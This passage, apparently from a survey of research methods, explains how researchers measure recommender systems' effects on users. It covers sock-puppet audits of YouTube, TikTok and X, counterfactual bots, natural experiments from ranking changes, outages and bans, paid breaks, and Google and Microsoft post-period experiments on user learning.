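A browsing panel cannot show this pattern because it does not record the items people ignored. A donated TikTok history contains many ignored items but not the system's predictions, which researchers would have to request from the company.

A lack of radicalization does not rule out manipulation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues expect systems trained for the long term to favour tastes that are easy to satisfy, and on a service with a large supply of mainstream videos, those may well be mainstream tastes. If a recommender steered people towards them, a study of the far right would find little cause for concern.

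## Automated test accounts

Some researchers study recommender systems with sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users. They call this kind of study an audit. Since they run the accounts themselves, they can record everything the service recommends, including items a browsing panel misses because nobody clicked on them.

### How an audit works

Most audits have five steps:

1. Create accounts that are alike in everything the service might react to, such as age, location and device.
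2. Give each account a history, usually by having it watch videos of one kind or follow chosen people.
3. Have each account follow a fixed rule, such as always playing the first recommendation.
4. Record what the service recommends along the way.
5. Compare accounts that differ in only one respect.

Each step can go wrong, so researchers take precautions. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each sock puppet only once so that traces of one test could not affect the next. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) checked about 60 recommended videos for each of its 25 accounts to make sure TikTok had picked up the account's intended political leaning. Without such a check, a lack of difference between accounts could simply mean that the platform had not registered their histories.

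Automated test accounts follow a fixed rule, which takes the user's choices out of the feedback loop. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) studied YouTube's news section during the 2022 French presidential campaign, using bots that ran more than 12,000 sessions. In each session, a bot picked a news video at random and then let autoplay choose the next four, without clicking, liking or searching. Any drift within a session therefore came from YouTube.

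The fairest comparison is between accounts with identical histories. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) cloned TikTok accounts by resending the same viewing record to TikTok. They trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then had the clones reject the topic in different ways over 200 more videos. Marking videos "Not Interested" usually reduced the topic in their feeds more than skipping did. When some of the clones went back to watching the topic, it often took over their feeds again. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened because TikTok had retained the old interest, since all the comparison accounts at that stage were skipping or rejecting the topic. A new account's feed might have filled with cooking videos just as quickly once it started watching them.

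### An audit of YouTube

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 sock puppets. They first needed a political score for each video, so they looked up who had tweeted it and counted how many prominent figures on the left (*L*) and right (*R*) those people followed:

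slant = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

Each video has a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right), based on which figures its sharers follow. For example, a video whose sharers follow 15 figures on the right and 5 on the left scores 0.5. The researchers divided the scores into five equal bands, from "very left" to "very right". Each sock puppet watched 100 videos from one band for 30 seconds each, opened the YouTube homepage, and then followed a trail of 20 "up next" recommendations.

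The training clearly affected the homepage. A very-right video came first for 65.5% of the sock puppets trained on very-right videos, compared with 24.1% of those trained on centrist ones. A very-left video came first for 58.0% of those trained on very-left videos. The recommendations were still more mixed than each sock puppet's training videos, which all came from one band.

There was much less evidence that the videos became more extreme along the trail. For the very-right sock puppets, the share of very-right videos was 1.7 times its starting level at the first step, but only about 1.4 times by the twentieth. The average slant of the very-right videos they watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79. On the very left, the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79.

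Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined, but 36.1% of sock puppets encountered at least one such channel. Small rates add up over a long trail. If the chance were a constant 2% at each step, about a third of 20-step trails would include at least one such recommendation.

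The researchers suspect that YouTube's system leaned to the right, partly because sock puppets trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right video got right-leaning homepages. But another team's audit, also published in 2023, found that YouTube's political recommendations in the United States leaned left, as the team notes in *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. Audits of the same service can use different training videos, score slant differently and run at different times, so a single audit is weak evidence of a general political bias.

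### TikTok and X around the 2024 election

The same team then studied TikTok in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). They set up 21 new accounts a week from late April to early November 2024, each on its own phone with a location in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent one day watching up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party and the next six watching whatever the "For You" feed played. Some in Georgia skipped the first day's viewing. Of 567 attempted runs, 323 succeeded, producing 284,093 recommendations. Language models classified the 26% that had English transcripts.

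Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacks. They saw videos attacking their own party 14.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the Republican accounts. Political content rose sharply after the training and then declined over the run, but stayed well above the level for untrained accounts.

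Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models in which only likes, comments, plays and follower counts determined the recommendations. The models predicted a much smaller skew than the researchers had observed. But eight of the 12 Democratic sources of training videos were officeholders, while the Republican sources were more often independent creators. TikTok may therefore have been responding to a taste for independent commentators rather than for a party.

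In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 accounts on X from early October to mid-November 2024 and collected 9.79 million posts. A quarter of the accounts followed left-leaning media and leading Democrats, a quarter right-leaning media and leading Republicans, a quarter a balanced mix, and the rest nobody. None of the accounts clicked, liked or replied.

For the accounts that followed nobody, Ye and colleagues ranked authors by how often their posts appeared, with more weight on posts near the top of the feed. Right-leaning authors in the top 20 accounted for 30% of exposure and left-leaning ones for 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. These test accounts had expressed no political preference, although X required each to pick at least three interests, which the researchers chose at random. The rightward lean could come from the ranking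 itself or from what was popular on X at the time.

To see what following a few partisans does, the researchers compared an author's weighted appearances per 1,000 posts in partisan feeds (*E*ₚ) and in balanced feeds (*E*ᵦ):

amplification = (*E*ₚ + 1) / (*E*ᵦ + 1) − 1

An author who appears twice per 1,000 posts in left-leaning feeds and once in balanced ones has an amplification of (2 + 1)/(1 + 1) − 1, or 50%. The authors X amplified for left-leaning accounts had an average amplification of 37%, and those it amplified for right-leaning accounts averaged 30%. The accounts did not follow these authors, most of whom were commentators who shared the account's politics.

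An audit of TikTok a year later produced different results. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each video matched the account's assigned interest and stance. The accounts watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. On US politics, the feeds drifted towards left-leaning videos, which the researchers think may reflect events in the country. On vaccines and climate change, TikTok tended to steer accounts towards neutral content. TikTok's system may have changed since 2024, but the audits also used different methods. The 2024 audit used phones, whereas Pecher and colleagues used TikTok's website, and their accounts kept signalling what they liked after the training had ended.

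### Bots that copy real people

An audit can show that an account with a far-right history gets far-right recommendations, but a person with that history might have chosen even more far-right videos without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the difference between what users watch with and without recommendations in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They also wanted more realistic histories, since earlier sock puppets had watched a higher concentration of extreme content than any real user does.

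The researchers took 120-video histories from a Nielsen browsing panel that ran from October 2021 to December 2022 and chose 125 "focal users", of whom 32 watched almost entirely centrist videos and 93 watched a lot of far-right video. Histories with a lot of far-right video made up only about 1% of the total, so a random sample would have contained very few. The researchers classified users by their first 60 videos alone, so extreme viewing later in a history could not affect who was chosen.

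For each focal user, four bots logged in to YouTube and played the same 60 videos, which gave the recommender the same evidence about each bot. For the next 60 videos, the control bot continued with the real person's history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations, each using a different rule. The researchers repeated the procedure two or three times for most focal users because YouTube can respond differently to identical accounts. They collected 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos each.

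They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. The average score is zero, the SD is 0.08, and anything more than two SDs to the right counts as far-right. They then defined a user's preference as a gap between two paths:

preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos

Suppose the control bot's later videos average 0.20 and those of a bot that follows recommendations average 0.08. The preference is the difference, 0.12, so the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have led her to. A negative number would mean the recommender was pushing towards the right.

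| Bot's rule for the last 60 videos | Baseline gap from the control | In SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Play the first video in the sidebar | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Play a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Play a random video from the top 15 on the homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

These baseline gaps come from a regression that also accounts for the mix of videos in the first half. All three are positive, so following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing. The gap was small for centrist users and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. Each additional far-right video in the first half widened the gap by about 0.003, so 20 more would widen it by roughly 0.06. The gap did not change as the bots went further along their paths. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found similar results for far-left users, and for far-right users whose bots also subscribed to their favourite channels.

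The experiment also helps explain why people in the earlier YouTube panel watched more far-right videos after a burst of them. After bursts of three or four far-right videos, the gap between the control bot and the other bots was wider than usual. The later viewing therefore came from people's own choices rather than a surge in far-right recommendations.

These results are compatible with those of Haroon and colleagues, who compared accounts with one another, because a recommender can suggest more far-right videos to a user with a far-right history than to one with a centrist history, and still suggest fewer than the far-right user was already watching.

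### How quickly the recommender forgets

In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured forgetting time, the number of videos a user must watch after changing habits before the recommendations look like those of someone who never had the old habit. Each bot watched 30 videos from the history of one of 44 far-right viewers, then switched to the history of a centrist viewer.

Within about 30 videos of switching, the bots' sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist user's. The homepage's average score also became moderate after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage took longer. One likely reason for the difference is that the sidebar depends heavily on the video now playing, while the homepage draws on a longer record.

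Forgetting time is a property of the recommender's state and does not measure how long a person's interest lasts. The bots watched the 30 moderate videos needed to clear the sidebar because the researchers had programmed them to, so the test does not show whether a person would ever watch them.

### What a bot can't reveal

A sock puppet has no preferences, so it can't show whether a recommender changes them. In the TikTok audit by Pecher et al., GPT-4.1 applied the same assigned stance throughout the study, however many opposing videos appeared, whereas a person might have been persuaded or become bored. Haroon et al. and Ibrahim et al. acknowledge that they measured exposure, not its effect on attitudes.

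Copying real histories makes a bot's viewing realistic, but the formula then counts whatever the person watched as her own preference, even if past recommendations shaped it. Suppose two women watched videos in 2022 with the same average score of 0.20. One has always liked such videos. The other preferred videos averaging 0.05 until years of YouTube recommendations changed her taste. If their recorded histories are the same, their bots will play the same videos and receive the same kinds of recommendations, and the formula will give both women a preference of 0.12.

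The control path also reflects current recommendations, because the real person chose her later 60 videos while YouTube was recommending videos to her. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in her sidebar are always far-right and she always picks one of those. A bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video only 10% of the time, so the recommender will appear to moderate her viewing. Yet if the sidebar had offered no far-right videos, she might have watched something milder. The experiment compares choosing freely on YouTube with following its recommendations, and neither path shows what she would have watched without a recommender.

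"Less partisan" may also mean less political. The scores cover channels of all kinds, so a bot that drifted from far-right commentary to cooking would count as having moved to the centre.

The bots ran in early 2023 and compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" content. Nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period after that change.

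The experiment measures which way the system was pushing viewers at one moment. In early 2023, someone who watched far-right videos and then let YouTube choose would, on average, have seen milder ones. This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations were then leading such viewers further right, but it doesn't show how they came to watch far-right videos in the first place.

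### Exposures that could have changed a taste

Audits can narrow down the possible causes of a change in taste, because a feed can only change people through what it shows them. If someone's politics moved to the right after she joined X in October 2024, X could have shown her right-leaning posts before she expressed any political preference, as it did with the test accounts that followed nobody. The like-minded commentators that X recommended to partisan accounts might have strengthened a leaning, but the accounts had to show that leaning first. If an audit finds that a service almost never recommends some kind of video to people with a given history, its recommendations are unlikely to have given those people a new taste for such videos.

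Forgetting times help researchers study real people. If a former far-right viewer has watched 30 moderate videos and still searches for far-right ones, the sidebar is probably no longer the reason. Her homepage might be, so a researcher would have to record that too.

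## Ranking changes, outages, bans and paid breaks

Bots can record what a service recommends, but studying what happens to users when it stops requires real people. Companies and governments sometimes make such studies possible by changing a ranking or cutting off a service. The change is a natural experiment if users don't control it and it affects exposure for some people but not others.

*Natural Experiments* (2020) argues that these events differ in kind from randomized experiments. No one randomly assigned who would be affected, so researchers have to argue that the comparison group shows what would have happened without the event.

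### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a music service changes its ranking in Canada but not in Australia, and measures jazz's share of plays in the month before and the month after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (new ranking) | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Australia (old ranking) | 14% | 17% | +3 points |

Jazz's share of listening rose 3 points in Australia, which didn't get the new ranking, so something else raised it. If that also raised the share by 3 points in Canada, the new ranking accounts for the other 3 points of Canada's 6-point rise. This calculation is called difference-in-differences. The two countries' shares can start at different levels, but the estimate is correct only if both would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking.

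Nobody can observe what Canadians would have played under the old ranking, so researchers check whether jazz's share followed similar trends in both countries in earlier months. If jazz had already been gaining 2 points a month more in Canada than in Australia, the ranking would account for only 1 of the 3 points. The estimate also depends on whether growth is compared in points or in proportion. Australia's share grew by about a fifth, and the same proportional growth would have taken Canada to 12.1%, which makes the estimated effect 3.9 points. The comparison assumes that the new ranking has no effect on Australians, which is harder to guarantee when the comparison group is a rival service that users can switch to.

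### Amazon clicks that would have happened anyway

A shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat may have been about to search for a hat anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, call this a convenience click, and tried to measure how many clicks on recommendations are convenience clicks. They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing toolbar. The records showed whether each visit to a product page came from a recommendation, a search or somewhere else.

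They looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level. A jump alone isn't enough. When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, viewers may have become curious about his older books as well, and would have looked for them without any recommendation. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only the jumps during which direct visits to the recommended products stayed nearly constant. They could then attribute the extra clicks to the recommendations:

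causal click rate = extra clicks on recommendations ÷ extra visits to the product

Suppose a product normally gets 100 visits, which lead to 12 clicks on recommendations. One day it gets 1,000 extra visits and 30 extra clicks, so the causal rate is 3%. At that rate, the recommendations cause 3 of the usual 12 clicks, and shoppers would have made their way to the products in the other 9 without them. Sharma and colleagues also found a causal rate of about 3% in the real data, and concluded that at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened anyway.

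They regard the 25% they attribute to recommendations as an upper limit, partly because shoppers would search harder if Amazon removed recommendations everywhere. But the visitors in a sudden jump had more focused interests than ordinary visitors, and someone who has come for one particular book may ignore suggestions that someone browsing would follow. Holding demand constant also favoured products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimated rate. Recommendations produce about 30% of Amazon's page views, so if a quarter of those views are causal, recommendations add roughly 8% to traffic. This is consistent with a randomized experiment on a Latin American shopping site, which withheld recommendations from some of its 600,000 users and found that recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%.

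The study measures behaviour, specifically page views, most of which seem to reflect demand that existed before the click. It can't show where that demand came from. If Amazon's earlier recommendations had given a shopper a taste for expensive hats, her next hat would still count as one she would have found anyway.

### Twitter, Facebook and YouTube change their feeds

In March 2016 Twitter replaced its reverse-chronological timeline with one selected by an algorithm. *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz, Jönköping University, 2024) studied the change using German newspapers' tweets, with the same newspapers' Facebook posts as the comparison. Within 30 days, likes on the tweets rose by 20% and retweets by 15%. Outlets and topics that were already popular gained most, and sensationalist content gained more than quality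 news. Likes and retweets are behaviour, and they would rise if the algorithm showed popular tweets to more people, without anyone developing a taste for sensational news.

In December 2017 Facebook demoted "engagement bait", posts that goad people into liking or sharing them, and in January 2018 it began to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared the proportional change in visits from Facebook to 136 news sites with the change in visits from Twitter. If visits from Facebook fell to 77% of their old level while visits from Twitter fell to 90%, the effect would be 0.77 ÷ 0.90 = 0.86, or a drop of 14%.

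Chiou and Tucker also found a 14% drop after the December change, though it was significant only at the 10% level. They found no measurable effect of the January change, which had alarmed publishers far more. Neither result is very secure. The margin of error for January runs from a loss of about 19% to a gain of 14%, so the publishers could have been right to worry. To check for parallel trends, Chiou and Tucker pretended that a change had happened in November, before either real one, and estimated an "effect" of about a 20% drop. They are reassured that this drop was not statistically significant, but it is larger than the one they attribute to Facebook. Their data also end in March 2018, too early to show an effect that built up over several months.

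*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) counted shares, which are behaviour, as visits to news sites are. In the first half of 2018, Facebook users shared local Democratic parties' posts 222,297 times and local Republican parties' posts 150,862 times, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). A year later, shares of Democratic posts had nearly quadrupled to 800,659, while shares of Republican posts had risen elevenfold to 1,684,586. Reuning and colleagues used a statistical model to date the shift to near the end of 2018, which matched reports of a change in Facebook's algorithm. They say only that a link "seems possible". The midterm elections fell at about the same time, but any explanation based on them would have to account for the shift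 being unique to Facebook.

YouTube's change is better documented because outsiders were recording its recommendations. On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending, but not remove, "borderline" videos and those that could misinform people in harmful ways. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that tracked how often YouTube recommended videos from a network of politically extreme channels. These videos made up 7.8% of sampled recommendations in early February and 0.4% in the two weeks after 15 February. YouTube also reported that watch time of borderline videos from recommendations fell by 50% and later by 70%, but it did not release the data, according to an article republished by the Social Science Research Council.

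Buntain and colleagues then asked whether people on Twitter and Reddit, where YouTube doesn't control the ranking, went on sharing such videos. They compared the four months before the announcement with the four months after it:

| Share of YouTube links going to | Change on Twitter | Change on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Videos labelled as conspiracy theories | −21% | −41% |
| The politically extreme channels | −5% | −19% |
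| All videos from conspiracy-oriented channels | +29% | +5% |
| Mainstream news channels | +46% | +19% |

A model that accounted for earlier sharing confirmed downward trends for the first two groups on both sites. For the conspiracy-oriented channels, the only significant rise was on Reddit, at about 16%.

The largest drop may be partly an artefact of how other researchers compiled the list of conspiracy videos. They drew it from YouTube's own recommendations, so a new video that YouTube never recommended could not get onto the list, however often people shared it. The figures for whole channels avoid this problem, but they are mixed. The Twitter data are also harder to interpret because, a week after the announcement, YouTube removed a feature that automatically tweeted users' activity.

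Sharing elsewhere is still behaviour, and it can fall without any change in tastes, because people can't share videos they never come across and a smaller audience would share less. None of these studies of ranking changes asked people to choose from a fixed set, so none measured preference.

### When a service disappears

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down worldwide for about six hours. With no unaffected country to use as a comparison, the analytics company Chartbeat used the same time a week earlier and found that traffic to web pages was up 38% at the peak, according to the Benton Institute's *When Facebook went down this week, traffic to news sites went up*. *Competitive vs. Complementary Effects in Online Social Networks and News Consumption* reports that one major news site lost visitors during an earlier Facebook outage, and that the loss outlasted the outage.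 The findings are compatible if Facebook competes with news sites in general for people's time but sends a lot of readers to some of them.

Rehse and Valet (2025), in *Competition Among Digital Services*, followed thousands of people in Spain and the United States on their phones and computers around a six-hour Meta outage. People switched mostly to other social media and messaging services, and switched more as the outage went on. They also used services outside Meta more after access returned. This may not show that their tastes changed, because six hours is very little time, and a person who had just set up another messaging app might keep using it because her friends had done the same. Valet says in ZEW's *Digital Markets Act* that reliable conclusions about long-term switching need more data.

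TikTok's shutdown in the United States in January 2025 lasted about 14 hours. Traffic averaged about 30% below its earlier level in the first week and recovered only gradually, according to figures cited in *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?* (2024). This may partly reflect limited access rather than a broken habit, because app stores blocked new installations for 25 days and people who had deleted the app could not easily return. Facebook took the largest share of the time they freed up, according to the court opinion quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout with FTC Over Instagram WhatsApp Deals*.

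India's ban on TikTok, imposed in 2020, has lasted much longer. PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta* reports that Indians' time on Facebook rose by over 60% and on Instagram roughly doubled, compared with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected places chosen because it tracked India closely before the ban. Instagram launched its short-video feature, Reels, in August 2020, and Indian audiences and creators got used to Reels and YouTube Shorts, according to TIME's *What Happened When India Banned TikTok*. The taste for short videos evidently outlasted access to TikTok, where many people had first watched them. The ban doesn't show whether TikTok's ranking had created that taste, and the replacements have their own recommenders.

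Nepal also banned TikTok, and researchers there asked users what they missed (*Regulating Social Media*, 2025). Some said no other platform could match its recommendations. Others missed the tools for making videos together, an interface that older people could manage, or its openness to new artists and women. Because the ban removed the whole service at once, these answers can't show how much people's use depended on the recommendations.

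*A Blue Start* (2025) shows that new accounts and new follows on Bluesky, a rival to X, jumped when Brazil suspended X on 30 August 2024. Opening an account is a weak sign of a lasting move. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) found that posting on Bluesky did not grow in line with its membership in 2024, and by December only about 2.4 million people a day were active. These totals cover all countries, so they do not show how many Brazilians stayed on Bluesky after X came back.

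Australia's rule against social media accounts for under-16s, in force since 10 December 2025 according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), allows a different comparison, between age groups. Researchers could follow Australians aged 15 and 17, and use people of the same ages in a country without a ban to account for ordinary differences between the two groups. When the younger group turned 16 and opened new accounts, they would make their first choices before a recommender had learned much about them. The comparison would be less reliable if many 15-year-olds evaded the age checks, or if the ban also affected the 17-year-olds because their younger friends had left.

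### Paying people to stay away

Researchers can create their own comparison group by paying randomly chosen people to stop using a platform. Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Several weeks after the payments ended, those who had taken the break were still using the Facebook app over a fifth less than the control group. They had also come to value the service less.

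Aridor (2022), in *Drivers of Digital Attention*, similarly found that after Instagram was blocked on participants' phones for a week or two, their average daily use was lower than it had been before the block. Both results suggest state dependence, meaning that using a service now makes people use it more later. But the habit of opening the app could weaken without any change in which posts people like when they open it.

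The political results are mixed. In the 2018 experiment, the break made people's views on issues less polarized but had no clear effect on their feelings towards the other party. The columnist Stephen L. Carter quotes the finding that they also spent 15% less time on news and did not make up for it from other sources, and they knew less about current events afterwards. Allcott and colleagues ran a larger experiment before the 2020 election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users, and paid some of them to stay off the platforms for six weeks. Political participation fell, mostly online, but the effects on polarization, in both feelings and views on issues, were close to zero and precisely estimated.

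In an experiment by John List, an economist working for Meta, people paid to cut their use of one ranked feed spent much of their time on others. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) considered the experiment in the competition case against the company. List recruited 6,000 people and paid a random group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram over four weeks. They cut their use by about two-thirds. To find the closest substitutes, List divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of people's time. An app that took 10% of the freed time and had held 5% before would score 2. For people cutting down on Facebook, Instagram scored 4, TikTok 2.7 and YouTube 2.1.

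### What leaves along with the ranking

Deactivating Facebook removes its ranking, but also friends' posts, group events, links to news and the habit of checking the app. Bans and outages remove the same things for everyone at once, which also changes the alternatives. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared losing an app alone with losing it when everyone does. They surveyed 900 young American TikTok users in early January 2025, when users did not know whether the app would still be available at the end of the month. Participants stated the payment they would require to give up another app if TikTok stayed, if they alone had to leave TikTok, and if everyone did.

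When participants had to leave TikTok on their own, the share who valued Instagram more exceeded the share who valued it less by 14 percentage points. Under a ban, the gap was 48 points. For Snapchat, which people use mainly for messages, the gap was almost zero when one person left TikTok and 15 points when everyone did. Participants expected their friends and favourite creators to switch too if TikTok was banned. Switching after a ban is therefore better evidence of where other people went than of how TikTok's ranking had changed anyone's taste.

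Outages, bans and paid breaks remove more than ranking, but they can still give an upper bound on its effect if everything else they remove affects the outcome in the same direction. That is a fair assumption for time spent on Facebook, because friends, news and ranking all give people reasons to open it. If a break from the whole service cuts someone's total screen time by 30 minutes a day, removing only the ranking should cut it by at most 30 minutes.

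The assumption is much less plausible for politics. Suppose Facebook's ranking widens affective polarization by 0.10 SD while posts from friends with mixed views narrow it by 0.08 SD. Removing both would reduce polarization by only 0.02 SD, which would hide most of the ranking's effect. A fairer test would change the ranking but keep each user's friends the same, for example by assigning some users a chronological feed.

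Paid breaks also compare using a platform with whatever people do instead. If a participant spends her break on TikTok, and TikTok's ranking affects her politics as Facebook's did, her answers may not change even though both rankings matter. A short break also may not undo an older effect. If years of ranked posts have turned someone against the other party, six weeks without Facebook may leave her just as hostile, and her answers would stay the same, as they would if the ranking had never affected her.

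## Platform experiments that keep measuring after treatment ends

A company can change the ranking for randomly chosen users without changing their friends, social groups or news. But while the two experimental groups get different feeds, they may click on different things only because they are shown different things. Some experimenters therefore add a post-period, in which both groups get the same treatment again and the company keeps measuring. Any remaining difference is carry-over from what the groups experienced earlier.

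### Ads on Google search

Google's search-ads team used this design to find out whether bad or excessive advertising teaches people to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang presented the method in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) and later explained it in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Before the experiment, both groups see the same ads, to check that the groups are alike. One group then gets a new treatment, such as more ads per page, usually for about three months. In the post-period, both groups see the same ads again.

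Changes in the gap between the groups during the three months do not reliably show how users are changing, because the immediate effect of showing more ads also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. These variations can obscure the slower change in users, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to remove them with a statistical model.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment is over, so the team added a second experiment. Every day, Google draws a new random group from a large pool of users who otherwise see the usual ads, and shows it the new treatment for that day only. On any given day, this group and the long-treated group see ads under the same rules, but only one of them has had months to get used to them. The difference between them is user learning, the experimenters' name for a lasting change in how users respond, caused by earlier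 treatment:

user learning on day *t* = click rate of users treated since the start − click rate of users treated only on day *t*

Suppose Google tests a page with more ads. These invented figures show clicks on ads per 100 searches:

| Group | Earlier ads | Day 90, during the test | First day of the post-period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual | 10.0 (usual ads) | 10.0 (usual ads) |
| Drawn that day | Usual | 11.0 (more ads) | – |
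| Treated throughout | More | 9.9 (more ads) | 9.0 (usual ads) |

On day 90, user learning is 9.9 − 11.0 = −1.1 clicks, or −10%. The post-period comparison also gives −10%, since 9.0 is 10% below 10.0. A one-day test would have shown a gain of 1 click per 100 searches, but after three months showing extra ads brings in slightly fewer clicks than showing the usual number.

The learning may also be incomplete. If half of the remaining change happens every 30 days, 87.5% of the total change has happened by day 90, and the eventual figure is −1.1 ÷ 0.875, or about −1.26. The extra ads would then reduce clicks by about 0.26 per 100 searches in the long run. Google's data partly support this kind of extrapolation. In ten experiments that varied the number of ads or how the system ranked them, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along curves of roughly this shape, at similar speeds.

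People who had seen irrelevant ads, or had clicked through to poor pages, became less likely to click on ads, which the team calls ads blindness. Good ads made people more likely to click, which the team calls ads sightedness. Google responded by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

These are lasting changes in people caused by what a ranking showed them, and the measurements compare users facing the same rules. However, they may be changes in belief rather than preference. Someone who has clicked on ten useless ads has good reason to expect the eleventh to be useless, but may still want the same shoes at the same price as before.

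User learning can have even less to do with taste. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news homepage that replaced a button linking to Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%. The increase then shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think that people kept clicking because the button no longer did what they expected, and gradually realized it had changed. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying its users.

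### Finding user learning in an ordinary experiment

Daily re-randomization needs special machinery, so Sadeghi and colleagues proposed a difference-in-differences estimate that works with any two-group test. If *T* and *C* are the averages for the treated and control groups,

user learning at time *t* = (*T*ₜ − *T*₁) − (*C*ₜ − *C*₁)

In the example, if the extra ads brought in 11.0 clicks on day 1 and the usual ads 10.0, the shortcut gives (9.9 − 11.0) − (10.0 − 10.0) = −1.1, as before. The shortcut works only if the immediate effect stays the same. If December shoppers welcome extra ads, so that newly treated users would click 11.5 times instead of 11.0, the formula counts the extra half click as learning. A comparison with newly treated users avoids this error because both groups are shopping in December.

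In return, the shortcut is more precise than a version of Google's design in which separate groups start the treatment one after another. Sadeghi and colleagues show that with *n* users divided among *k* groups, the variance of that staggered design's estimate is 2*k*σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance between users. The variance of the shortcut's estimate is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/*n*, where ρ is the correlation between a user's behaviour at the two times. With 14 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the staggered design has seven times the variance. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) recovers much of the lost precision by comparing every pair of groups that started at different times and giving more weight to the more precise comparisons. In the paper's simulations, this halved the width of the confidence intervals.

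### The profile changes too

All these estimates count the difference between long-treated and newly treated users as a change in the users. On a personalized service, the two groups also differ in what the system has stored about them. Suppose a music service gives half its listeners a jazz-heavy ranking for six months and then returns everyone to the usual one. The same software now ranks music for both groups, but one group's profiles contain six months of jazz, so its members still get more jazz recommendations. Drawing a new group every day does not remove this difference, because newly treated listeners have profiles built under the usual ranking.

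Munro and colleagues (2023) proved in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* that Google's daily design gives a biased estimate of user learning when a system personalizes. They propose experimenting on the personalization as well as the treatment, so that a user's experience and the system's record of it can vary separately. This separates the treatment's effect through the user from its effect through the profile. With added assumptions about how the effects develop over time, a medium-length experiment can also give a long-term estimate. In simulations, their designs recovered the true effects.

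Four groups are enough to show the logic. After the six months, imagine that the service builds each listener's recommendations either from her own profile or from that of a listener in the other half who had the same tastes at the start. The invented figures are jazz's share of plays in the following week:

| Listener's own six months | Profile from jazz-heavy months | Profile from usual months |
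|---|---|---|
| Jazz-heavy | 18% | 13% |
| Usual | 14% | 10% |

An ordinary post-period comparison, 18% against 10%, shows 8 points of carry-over. Among listeners whose recommendations come from a usual profile, the jazz-heavy months made a difference of only 3 points (13% against 10%), which is the part the listeners themselves carried over. The other 5 points, from 13% to 18%, come from the profile. This split depends on the order of the comparison. With jazz-heavy profiles, the listeners' part is 4 points, and the profile's part, measured among listeners with usual months, is also 4. No single division of the 8 points is correct, because the profile has a slightly larger effect on listeners who had the jazz-heavy months.

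Swapping profiles is awkward, and a service could intervene in simpler ways:

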